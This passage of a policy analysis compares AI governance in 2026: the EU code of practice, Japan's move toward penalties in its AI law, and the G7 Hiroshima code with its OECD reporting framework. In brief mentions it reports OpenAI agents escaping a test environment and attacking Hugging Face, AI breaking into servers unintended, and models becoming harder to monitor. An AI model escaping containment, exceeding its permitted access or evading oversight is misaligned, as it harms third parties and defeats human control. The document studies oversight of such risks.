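| DeepSeek | No | F |

Meta did better than two companies that had signed the code. Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the overall ranking, and the Future of Life Institute told it to publish a full framework. This alone does not show that Mistral broke the code, because it may have sent a framework to the AI Office, and the safety chapter applies only to companies with systemic-risk models.

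The findings about xAI are more serious. The index found no procedure linking breaches of xAI's danger thresholds to decisions about release. If that is accurate, xAI's framework lacks the central step of the one chapter the company signed. The index also recommends that OpenAI and Google DeepMind make their thresholds measurable, which the code already requires. It recommends that Anthropic replace qualitative thresholds with numbers, but the code does not require numbers, so this is weaker evidence of a breach of the code.

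Another problem is who inside a company can stop a release. OpenAI's leaders can override its internal safety advisory group, and according to the index, it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a release against the executives' wishes. The code requires clear responsibilities but does not give a safety team a veto. It offers a model in which a board committee oversees risk and at least one executive with no responsibility for research or products monitors it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published in October, adds a detailed checklist for assigning these roles.

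The most important change may be that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Some of the revised pledges depend on what competitors do. The code bars a signatory from proceeding with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, whatever its rivals do. It does leave room for a signatory to argue that a risk is acceptable because a rival's model already creates it, and the AI Office would have to decide whether that justification was good enough.

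Signing has had little visible effect on transparency either. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, scored the transparency of 39 models. Those from signatories averaged 27.6 and the others 26.3. Signatories scored clearly higher for information on how to use and deploy a model, but lower for information on training data and on computing power and energy. The comparison is rough because it includes only four signatories and the other group probably contains more open models, whose developers have to document more. Also, the code's transparency chapter mainly requires documents for regulators and business customers, not for the public.

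In an open letter in November 2026, campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to enforce the code fully (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They complained that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Their criticism is fair, since the AI Office has few specialists of its own to run such checks.

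The Commission has started to ask for more information. According to Uuk, its latest questions to OpenAI and Anthropic are about reports that new models are harder to monitor, and about how the companies changed their risk assessments after recent incidents. The code says model reports should cover changes such as a model's written reasoning becoming harder for humans to understand, so the Commission can compare the answers with what the companies have already filed.

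### How far the code works as an international text

The code can already affect users outside Europe because its American signatories sell much the same models worldwide. A test they run for the AI Office can reveal a danger, or lead to a safeguard, that affects users everywhere. The Georgetown University think tank CSET suggests that the safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations of frontier developers globally.

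California's SB 53 could give parts of the code legal force in the United States, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. If a company used one framework for both jurisdictions, California's attorney general could also enforce its European commitments, at least those in the published version.

The code gives companies common terms and methods, but it does little to let regulators in different countries share evidence. Signatories send their model reports to the AI Office under the Act's confidentiality rules, and the code does not provide for sending them to regulators in Washington or Tokyo. The code is more open to outside material. Signatories may be able to rely on international standards, and they must consider relevant information from bodies that the AI Office endorses, such as the international network of AI safety institutes.

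Companies might keep following much of the code without the Act, because they had promised similar things before it existed. But their record with voluntary promises is a reason for doubt. They weakened their pledges to pause when competition meant that keeping them would put them at a disadvantage, and the Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the EU and the United States. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported OpenAI's account of how its work matched the code in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*. Meta had not signed the code, but its framework also improved, which suggests that the law, or the company's own reasons, mattered more than signing.

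According to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, self-regulation in Europe was long seen as a poor substitute for binding law, until legislators began to back codes with regulation. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) contrasts the EU's enforceable rules with a new American agreement that is not backed by regulation.

The code's commitments that depend most on the Act are probably those that open a company to outside scrutiny, such as providing unredacted reports and reporting incidents by fixed deadlines. These are also the commitments another government would find most useful.

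The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by about mid-2027. Signatories will then choose whether to sign the new version. If it is stricter, some could decline, and the Commission would have to rely on the Act itself to regulate them.

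## Japan's AI law and its turn towards penalties in 2026

Japan's AI law of May 2025 lets officials ask companies for information and give them advice, but a company that ignores them faces no penalty. In the EU, by contrast, the European Commission can enforce the AI Act even against a developer that refuses to sign the code of practice. Some companies refused to cooperate with Japanese officials, and in autumn 2026 the government started work on a bill that would let it issue orders and punish companies that disobey. The bill had not reached the Diet, Japan's parliament, by early December, so the 2025 law still applies unchanged.

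### A law to promote AI

The Diet passed the law on 28 May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. Its formal title describes it as an act to promote the research, development and use of AI. A summary by the Cabinet Office (内閣府), *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025), gives two reasons for the law: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many Japanese people were anxious about the technology. The government wanted Japan to become the easiest country in which to develop and use AI.

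Most of the law concerns the government itself. It created an AI strategy headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every minister. It also requires a national AI plan that covers areas including research, shared facilities and training. The government must take part in writing international rules and issue domestic guidelines that match them.

Articles 7 and 16 matter most to companies. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with national and local government measures. Under Article 16, the state must gather information on how AI is developing and analyse cases in which its improper use or development has infringed people's rights. Officials can then respond with guidance, advice, information and "other necessary measures". The duty to cooperate is binding, but neither article carries a penalty.

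This light design was deliberate. The government's AI Strategy Council and a study group under it met with 15 researchers, companies and others, then explained their reasoning in an interim report, summarised in AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ 概要*. They wanted to both encourage innovation and deal with risks by combining existing laws with guidelines. Criminal law, for example, already applies to fraud committed with the help of AI, and sector laws already govern many essential services. For the rest, they proposed guidelines based on the Hiroshima process, the G7 talks that Japan had led. They also wanted Japan's rules to work alongside those of other countries, which is easier if the domestic law adds few requirements of its own.

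The interim report called for further work on the rules once the first measures were in place, and the law requires the government to review how it is working and make changes if necessary. The 2026 revision therefore follows from this review clause, although it came much sooner than the government's enthusiasm for a light law might have suggested.

### From a promise to evaluate models to a draft with penalties

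The first national plan under the law dates from December 2025. Six months later, the government had drafted a revision because AI was advancing so quickly. The draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, with models such as Anthropic's Mythos in mind, and proposed closer cooperation with foreign governments and AI developers, according to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, which relays a report by the Japanese news agency Jiji Press. The draft came out within ten days of the US order that cut Japanese users off from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, but the report links the revision to the misuse of AI, not to the loss of access.

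The strategy headquarters settled its draft of the new plan on 10 July. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks, published in 首相官邸's *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), were mostly about investment, including in AI for robots and for particular industries. She also promised to strengthen Japan's AI Safety Institute and to review the AI law and related rules so that the government could evaluate high-performance AI, but she did not mention penalties.

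The review went to a working group of seven: three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the Japanese AI company ABEJA, and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. At their first meeting, on 28 October, Akihisa Shiozaki, the state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them that the debate could no longer be simply about tightening or loosening regulation. The minutes give the members' remarks without naming the speakers, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the group's papers.

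Several members thought Article 16 was too weak. One said voluntary information-gathering worked in some places and not in others, and another comment was that it might be time to require some disclosures by law. The article's provision on analysing harmful cases applies only after someone's rights have been infringed. It is doubtful whether officials can use it to demand a report before a danger has caused harm, when the report would be most useful. Sector laws don't fill the gap, because they mainly regulate how people use AI, not how developers build and test it.

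Other members did not want an AI law to take over problems that privacy or sector laws could handle. They also warned that companies would hold back if they couldn't tell whether the rules covered them.

On 11 November officials presented a draft that tried to address both concerns. It separated AI systems above a certain level of capability from the rest, and a few specified kinds of risk from all others. The officials saw a strong need for binding law only where a highly capable system poses one of the specified risks. Existing laws and guidelines would cover all other cases. For instance, the new rules would apply to a highly capable chatbot that helps someone attack a power grid, but not to the same chatbot giving bad financial advice.

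The officials also distinguished companies that provide AI services from the people and businesses that use them. Criminal and sector laws already cover much of what users do wrong, but the officials found no equivalent for providers. This gap was the weak point in the 2025 reasoning, which had relied on existing laws to handle most of the risk. The draft therefore proposed requiring providers above the capability line to take safety measures and report to the state. The government could recommend improvements and, if necessary, issue orders backed by penalties.

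### What the companies asked for

The working group heard from six companies the same day: NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions from Japan, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI from the United States. The presentations by Sakana AI and OpenAI are not public. In their public presentations, Google, Anthropic's Japanese arm and SB Intuitions, which develops Japanese language models, disagreed over what the law should do, as 日本時事新聞 describes.

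Anthropic Japan went furthest in asking for regulation. It called voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supported clear rules and government oversight, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report be valid in several countries, and proposed that answers to the Hiroshima reporting framework count towards a company's legal reporting duties.

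Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company offers its AI. If Japan required incident reports, Google wanted them to fit its existing system for reporting cyber incidents and to cover only events such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, whatever its size or country of origin and whether or not it publishes its model's weights.

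SB Intuitions, more concerned about paperwork and fairness, asked the government to request only the information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. It also warned that if the rules did not reach services run from abroad, the burden would fall on companies that took precautions in Japan.

Each position suits the company that holds it. Anthropic already has similar duties in California and Europe, so new ones in Japan would add fairly little work, especially if Japan accepted the same documents. Google's universal standard would cover competitors that release open models, including Chinese ones, which a rule aimed at a few leading developers might miss. SB Intuitions competes at home against much larger foreign companies.

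Arguments that serve a company's interests can still be right. The most important disagreement is over when a company should have to report. Google's approach would spare companies from reporting every failed test or minor fault, and would give officials fewer reports to read. But it would also keep the Japanese government from learning of a near miss, or of an attack abroad by a model that many Japanese people use. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face might not have had to be reported unless it caused serious damage in Japan. A government that wants to prevent harm needs some of that information earlier, and Anthropic's regular risk reports would provide it.

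### The inquiries that some companies did not answer

On 18 November the working group considered an outline of its conclusions in writing, without meeting. According to the outline, companies had not cooperated with some of the government's inquiries under Article 16. This was the most direct evidence so far of how Japan's voluntary approach had worked in practice.

The outline leaves out which companies refused, how many did and what officials had asked them. One refusal in three requests would suggest a wider problem than one in a hundred. The officials were also proposing new powers, which gave them a reason to mention failures. And a company may have had a defensible reason to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets or doubting that Article 16 covered the question.

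Even so, the finding is damaging for a system built on cooperation. Not every company answered the national government's requests, even though the law told businesses to cooperate and officials had tried hard to avoid burdening them. Under Article 16, officials could not even find out whether a company had a good reason for refusing, because they had no way to make it explain. An international code with no legal duty behind it is unlikely to get more cooperation.

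The refusals alone justify only a power to demand information, because they do not show that companies' safety measures were inadequate. The government could have proposed a much shorter bill that simply required companies to answer. It bases its case for safety duties on the gap in existing law and on fears that had grown during 2026 about cyberattacks, weapons and AI that behaves unexpectedly. In its outline, it also points out that California and the EU already impose duties on developers.

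### Penalties for disobedience, not for unsafe AI

The outline lists five things for the law to cover:

- a duty to take measures that keep people safe from the AI's risks
- a duty to report serious harm, and to answer when the state asks for a report
- powers for the state to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duties or disobeying an order
- a larger role for the AI Safety Institute

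The working group's approach to the fourth item is unusual among the frontier AI laws. The outline proposes "indirect penalties" for a company that fails to respond to the state, and rejects direct penalties for what a company does, or fails to do, in developing or using AI.

Suppose a chatbot popular in Japan gives workable instructions for breaking into hospital networks. With a direct penalty, the state could punish the provider for inadequate safeguards. With indirect penalties, officials would first ask the provider what had happened. If it answered, they could recommend stronger safeguards, and if it ignored the recommendation, they could order it to act. A provider that fixed the problem after the recommendation would not be penalised under this law, however much damage the chatbot had done, although it might still face claims under other laws.

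The outline is not entirely consistent about when penalties start. One passage applies them to companies that do not follow a recommendation, but the list of contents mentions only the reporting duties and orders. Press reports on the later draft bill describe a penalty only after a company has disobeyed an order. Under the reporting duty, a company could presumably also be liable for failing to report serious harm on its own initiative, before any official had asked it anything.

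The main argument for indirect penalties is that nobody yet knows exactly what adequate safety measures are for a new model. The EU's Article 55 has the same problem. Under the Japanese plan, the government must specify what it wants before it can punish anyone, so a company that honestly misjudges a risk gets a chance to correct its mistake. The plan also fits the working group's view that regulating AI development or use in itself would be wrong and that Japan's basic policy of promoting AI does not need to change.

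Requiring a recommendation and an order before a penalty weakens deterrence, because a company that saves money on safety risks little until it has received both. The European Commission and California's attorney general can both seek a penalty for the breach itself, without first issuing an order. The Japanese sequence could also be too slow for an emergency. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and a government could easily spend that long writing a recommendation. At the first meeting, a working group member raised emergency orders and direct penalties for threats to public safety, but the outline rejects direct penalties and its five items do not mention emergency orders.

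I think indirect penalties are a reasonable start for a government whose immediate problem is getting companies to answer its questions. They will work less well against a company that answers every question but still takes large risks.

The plan also needs officials who can judge whether a company's safeguards are good enough, so that they know what to order. This is probably why the outline includes the AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates the safety of AI models but was not among the four items of the earlier draft. The outline does not explain how far the institute's role would grow, but without access to the models, its staff would depend largely on what companies chose to tell them.

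### How the law would reach foreign companies

Under the outline, the law should cover an AI service, wherever the provider is based, if the AI is capable enough to play a central part in causing serious harm and people in Japan use it to a certain extent. The outline includes foreign companies because a law that covered only Japanese ones would miss most frontier AI. The working group may exempt specialised services whose design makes them low-risk.

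A test based on use in Japan gives the government a clear reason to regulate a foreign company, since the harm could happen there. It is also simple for companies that sell widely. But Anthropic first gave Mythos to selected partners, and a similar release in Japan might involve only a handful of banks and security firms. A test based on the number of users could then exclude the kind of model that prompted the review, unless the government also considers how important those users are.

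The outline is cautious about regulating companies that build another company's AI into their own products. If the original provider already has to make the model safe, applying the same duties to everyone who uses it would add cost without much benefit. Open models are harder to regulate because, once a developer has published the weights, a Japanese company can run the model on its own computers, and the developer may provide no service in Japan. Members of the working group pointed out that sometimes nobody knows who developed such a model. The government might then have to regulate the company running it, which may know little about how it was trained.

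The outline regulates companies that provide AI services, so it is unclear, as in the EU, whether it would apply to laboratory experiments with a model that its developer has never released. The draft of 11 November had left open which stages of research, development and service to regulate.

Enforcement abroad is also a problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have Japanese arms, which attended the hearing, so officials have someone to send an order to. A company with no staff or assets in Japan could ignore an order and then the penalty. Such companies would be the least likely to answer a voluntary request, so the law may have the least effect on the companies it is most needed for.

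### The draft bill of 27 November

On 27 November the government outlined the draft bill. Providers of advanced AI would have to report serious incidents and take measures to prevent cyberattacks. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish businesses that disobey. The drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, according to *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report carried by Tuoi Tre News.

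The safety duties had become more specific by then. IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a Chinese article based on coverage by Japan's Kyodo news agency, reports that providers would have to make their AI refuse dangerous questions, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They would also have to stop it from overstepping its limits, for instance by breaking into another company's servers without anyone intending it to. People who only use AI would not face penalties.

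The draft does not yet set the threshold that decides which companies it covers. Officials showed the working group the compute thresholds used by the EU and California, but did not choose either. At the first meeting, members heard the argument that Japan should also measure what a model can do, because developers will need less and less compute to reach the same ability. Companies would then need to know which tests the government will use, and the working group wants the criteria to be clear and predictable. The minimum level of use in Japan is also undecided.

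The size of the penalties is still uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to ¥100 million (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year for individuals, and inspections of company premises. These figures are provisional, because they do not appear in the Jiji and Kyodo reports and the outline of 18 November did not specify the type or amount of any penalty. If they are correct, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million and, for a company the size of Google, negligible and far below the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. Faisal also reports that the government could publicly name companies. That, or the risk of prison for a manager in Tokyo, would probably matter more to such a company than the fine.

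The working group wants the new rules to fit with those abroad. It recommends avoiding duplicate reports, protecting trade secrets and considering the burden on companies that already follow foreign laws. These recommendations would allow Japan to accept a report written for California or the EU, as Anthropic asked, but the outline does not commit it to doing so.

As of mid-November, the government planned to publish its full reform plan by the end of the year, IT之家 reported. The government has said only that it wants to finish the bill and submit it early. Faisal expects submission in the Diet's ordinary session of 2027, which usually opens in January. That timing is plausible, but even after a quick vote, the government would still have to settle the detailed criteria and give companies time to prepare. Until then, officials can request information about a frontier developer's activities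 but cannot require the developer to provide it.

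## The Hiroshima code of conduct and its reporting framework

Japanese officials cannot yet make a foreign AI developer answer their questions, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all published answers to a questionnaire that Japan helped bring about. The questionnaire covers how organisations apply the Hiroshima code, the voluntary code of conduct that the G7 agreed in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Companies and other organisations had filed 60 reports in response by the end of November 2026. Anyone can read the reports, but no official body checks their accuracy.

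### A text that Washington and Brussels could both accept

The G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. Less than six months later, they welcomed the finished code of conduct, which is for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. On 1 December, their digital ministers endorsed the whole package, which also contains guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses AI. Habuka and Socol de la Osa call the package the first of its kind that the G7's leaders had agreed.

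Japan used its G7 presidency to start a broad review of what developers should commit to, according to *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*, a statement by the American developer Inflection AI. An agreed G7 text offered Japan some influence over developers in California, and the government later built its domestic guidelines on it.

The code shows clear American influence. In July 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading developers. One of them, Inflection, later welcomed the code for building on those commitments and extending them beyond the United States. Eight of the code's eleven actions have a close counterpart in the White House list, including outside red-teaming, protection of model weights and watermarks for AI-generated content.

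The other three actions concern risk-management policies, technical standards, and personal data and intellectual property. These were prominent subjects in the EU's negotiations over its own law, and the code borrows terms from EU product law, such as "placement on the market". The EU was about to finish that binding statute and was unlikely to accept a code that replaced it, so the text lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way and asks companies to follow them while governments work on more lasting rules. This allowed the United States to keep relying mainly on promises from companies while the EU passed its law.

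### The eleven actions

The G7's eight-page *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* begins with two actions for finding and fixing dangers. Developers should test their systems throughout development, using both their own staff and independent outsiders, and watch for weaknesses and misuse after release. Its list of dangers is broader than California's. It includes weapons, cyberattacks and interference with critical infrastructure, but also discrimination, disinformation and models that copy themselves or train other models.

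Three more actions concern openness. Developers should publish a report on each significant new system, share information about risks and incidents with each other and with governments, and disclose how they manage risk. Another covers security against hackers and disloyal staff. Under two others, developers should help people recognise AI-generated material, and should protect personal data and copyright when they train models.

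The last three actions for developers are to prioritise safety research, build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and disease, and support international technical standards. These aims are worthwhile, but a company could hardly fail to meet them, since almost any large developer can point to a health or education project, for example.

The code also states that organisations should not develop or deploy AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights", which is close to a ban. However, it does not define "substantial" or name anyone to decide when a risk has become too large.

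### Commitments without thresholds or deadlines

The word "appropriate" appears more than 30 times in the code's eight pages. On security, for example, a developer's protection should be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved". The EU's code of practice instead specifies the skills, time and budget of the attackers that a developer must withstand. A security firm could test whether a developer meets the EU standard, but two competent firms could reasonably disagree about whether it meets the Hiroshima one.

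The action on incidents is even looser. Developers should "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents, but the Hiroshima code sets no deadline and does not define an incident. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a theft of model weights, whereas under the Hiroshima code a company could report one a year later and still argue that it had been working towards doing so.

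The third action calls for a public report on "all new significant releases", including test results and the system's limits, but sets no deadline. In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that normally contains this information. Fortune (2025) described this as an apparent violation of Google's promises, including its promise to follow the Hiroshima code. But it is hard to call a late report a breach when the code has no deadline. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring a report before or at release.

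The loose wording made it easier for seven countries and the EU, which had very different plans for regulation, to agree on the text in under six months. The EU code, which was backed by a statute, took a year to draft. Vague commitments also go out of date slowly, and a small company can follow them without a compliance department. But outsiders can rarely show that anyone has broken the code, so the quality of companies' own reports matters much more.

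### How the reporting framework works

The G7 promised in the code to develop ways of monitoring it. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to design a mechanism, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The OECD piloted the framework that summer and launched it on 7 February 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that had committed to taking part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

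An organisation can take part if its home country belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group that works with the OECD, or has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. China meets none of these conditions, so companies based there, such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, cannot take part. The criteria are otherwise broad, because the OECD defines advanced AI as systems that infer from their inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or text, which describes almost any modern AI product.

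The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering:

- how the organisation identifies and evaluates risks
- how it manages them and keeps its systems secure
- what it publishes about its systems
- who is responsible for risk, and how it handles incidents
- how it labels AI-generated content
- what safety research it funds
- what it does for the wider public

The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* links each section to the corresponding actions in the code. Most questions ask how the organisation does something, but one of the eight on risk evaluation asks only for a yes or no on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. No question asks for a test result.

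According to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff check only three things before publication: that the organisation comes from an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They do not assess the substance of the answers, so a company that wrote one vague sentence under each question would pass. The organisation vouches for the accuracy of its report, and the OECD puts the complete report online under the organisation's name.

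An organisation that commits to the code and completes a report can appear under the "HAIP brand", with its name and logo on the OECD's website. It has to report again at least once a year. The pilot rules allow the OECD to delist an organisation that misses this deadline, ignores a request for more information, makes inaccurate statements or acts inconsistently with its own report. Being delisted for either of the last two reasons could be a real sanction for a company that cares about its reputation. But because the OECD doesn't check the substance of the reports, it would probably have to learn about a false answer from a journalist, an employee or another government.

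A false answer in a Hiroshima report could also violate California law. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so California might end up enforcing part of a framework that has no penalties of its own.

### Who has reported

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 it published 31 reports under version 2.0 of the questionnaire, and four more followed by the end of November.

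Seven Japanese companies took part in the first round and seven in October 2026. Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT and Rakuten took part both times. SoftBank and Preferred Networks dropped out, at least for now, and Hitachi and the health company Ubie joined. The biggest change was in France, which had no reports in 2025 and nine in October 2026, more than Japan. France held the G7 presidency in 2026, and the OECD launched version 2.0 in Paris, so the growth may reflect local promotion more than wider demand.

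Few of these organisations develop frontier models. The October group includes the Paris transport operator RATP and a Korean preparatory school. The table shows which major developers had filed by 30 November 2026, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, and whether they had signed the EU's code of practice.

| Developer | Hiroshima report, 2025 | Hiroshima report, version 2.0 | EU code of practice |
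|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Signed |
| Google | Yes | Apparently yes | Signed |
| Amazon | Yes | No | Signed |
| Mistral | No | No | Signed |
| xAI | No | No | Safety chapter only |
| Meta | No | No | Not signed |

Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that the OECD (2026) named in May as having pledged to report using version 2.0. Only about 20 of those had done so by the end of November. Amazon had also been slow the first time, when it committed at the launch in February 2025, missed the April round and filed at the end of October. That report is now more than a year old, so the pilot rules allow the OECD to delist the company.

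As the last two columns show, Mistral and xAI accepted at least part of the much more demanding EU code but did not complete the Hiroshima questionnaire, whose answers nobody assesses. The EU code helps a company comply with a law it has to obey anyway, whereas a Hiroshima report mainly helps its reputation. Mistral and xAI evidently either did not think this worth the effort or have not got round to it.

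### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD revised the questionnaire partly because organisations had been unsure how to answer it. Version 2.0 separates model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only deploy AI, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It is also simpler for small companies and includes questions about AI agents, which the 2023 code does not mention by name.

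The most useful change is that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers. The OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that this lets readers see how many organisations report a practice and how each carries it out. A first result appeared on 1 December in the OECD's *Governing agentic AI*. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 reported specific ways of identifying agents' risks, but only eight described looking beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it can reach.

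That second figure is useful because tests of the model alone could easily miss a danger like the one behind the Hugging Face attack. The first questionnaire would have made this count difficult. But a ticked box shows only that an organisation reports a practice. The eight may assess their systems badly, and some of the other 18 may assess theirs well without reporting it.

### What researchers found in the reports

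The OECD's first analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, covered the initial 20 submissions. It reported that larger technology companies paid more attention to risks to society and had more advanced evaluation methods. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had made much progress with technical tools such as watermarks. Several participants found that preparing their submissions improved communication between their engineers, lawyers and executives.

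These findings describe what organisations wrote, and the OECD runs the framework, so an outside assessment carries more weight. The most thorough is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read all 24 reports available in late November 2025, received 110 survey responses and interviewed people, including some of the framework's designers. Unlike earlier researchers, they also sought out people who had not filed a report or did not know the framework well.

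Bogen and colleagues found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide policies, one focused on particular models and ten mixed the two. Some wrote as developers of AI and others as users. The report lengths they list range from 9 pages for a small German consultancy to 60 for Microsoft. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, although the company had far more to explain than most.

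The answers were also too general to check. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate their current practices from their plans. The form of the questions contributed to this, because a company asked whether it has a privacy policy can truthfully answer yes without explaining how it keeps personal details out of its training data.

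Some of the least detailed answers came from developers of large models, even though they have the staff to write more and face the most public scrutiny. They often referred readers to documents they had already published. Bogen and colleagues suggest that such companies prefer to manage their transparency through their own websites. The companies may also have seen little point in copying existing documents into a voluntary questionnaire.

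Researchers at the University of Tokyo had earlier interviewed 11 of the first participants and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They found that companies were writing for five different audiences, including international bodies and policymakers, which helps explain why the reports differ so much. They also proposed ranking or scoring the reports, but participants objected strongly, arguing that this would punish honesty and discourage others from taking part.

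The objection has some merit, because if graders had only vague prose to work with, a company that admitted a weakness would look worse than one that hid it. It is weaker against asking every developer for the same facts, such as how many days outside testers had with a model before release. Bogen and colleagues point out that without comparable facts, a careful company gets little credit for being better than its rivals, and that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their gaps. They recommend some minimum expectations, more numbers, and a clear statement of which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked.

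### Reading OpenAI's answers on risk

OpenAI's first *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes in some detail how the company evaluates risk. In response to a question about how organisations test whether a system is ready to leave development, OpenAI said that both people and automated tools attack its models to find weaknesses. Before launching GPT-4o, it gave more than 100 outside testers access to different versions of the model over several months. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI also named outside organisations that had tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes and the research group METR.

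The answer names testers whom a regulator could contact, indicates the scale of the work and links to documents with some of the results. It also shows how OpenAI's danger levels were supposed to work. A model with "High" capability needed sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them before OpenAI developed it further.

A regulator would most want to know what the testers found wrong with GPT-4o, which problems OpenAI fixed and how bad a result would have stopped the launch, but the report leaves all of this out. The safeguards had to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but OpenAI did not explain how much was sufficient. It listed the kinds of measurements it uses, such as how often its systems flag an output, but gave no figures. GPT-4o was almost a year old by then, so the example could not show whether newer models had received the same attention.

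Another answer looks different after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. Asked whether it tests models in secure environments, OpenAI said that it does and mentioned restricted access, logs and monitoring. This may have been accurate in 2025, because a secure environment can still fail and the company may have changed its methods afterwards. But the answer would not have helped readers judge how likely such an escape was. OpenAI would have needed to describe an attempt to break out and its result.

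In Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), seven of the eight answers on risk evaluation refer the reader to sections of the company's website, and the eighth is "yes". The website may well contain more detail than OpenAI's answers. But Anthropic last updated the page in July 2026, so anyone who follows the links now may not find what the company told readers in April 2025. This defeats one purpose of annual reports, which is to show how a company's practices change.

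The OECD published new reports from both companies in October 2026. The model reports they owe the European AI Office under the EU code of practice must contain far more, but are confidential. The public therefore sees only the general OECD reports, and Japanese officials have no right to see the more detailed EU ones.

### Using the same evidence for Brussels

A company that has done the European paperwork can reuse much of it for a Hiroshima report. In June 2026 the French AI safety centre CeSIA compared the new questionnaire with the AI Act and the EU code. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions touched on EU requirements and that 58% of those, or a little under half of all the questions, had strong or partial alignment. Some of that alignment is only partial, but the result suggests that a Hiroshima report adds fairly little work for a company already regulated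 in Europe.

Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, notes that in their first-round reports, organisations emphasised European legislation as a guide for their own AI policies. Some of the influence between the two systems therefore runs from the binding law to the voluntary framework.

The reverse, using a report to show compliance with another framework, is much harder. The OECD warns participants that a report does not count as compliance with any other framework, or as equivalent to it. A regulator would have little reason to treat it as either, because the answers are general and nobody has verified them.

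### The Friends Group and the 2026 action plan

Japan has also tried to spread the Hiroshima process beyond the G7. In May 2024 it launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the spirit of the process. Bogen and colleagues counted 57 countries and one region in the group in January 2026. By August it had grown to 69 countries and the EU, according to the Japanese news report *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). The Partners Community, a related group for companies and international organisations, had 52 members in October.

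The Hiroshima AI Process Action Plan 2026 followed in March. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the plan at their May meeting, as well as further expansion of the Friends Group to developing countries. In October Japan's internal affairs minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told his G7 colleagues that the Hiroshima process served as a common foundation for governing AI and needed to respond quickly to new risks. He said Japan could contribute by cooperating on evaluating risks and sharing information, using the Friends Group to spread the G7's values, and working with developing countries on safe and trustworthy AI.

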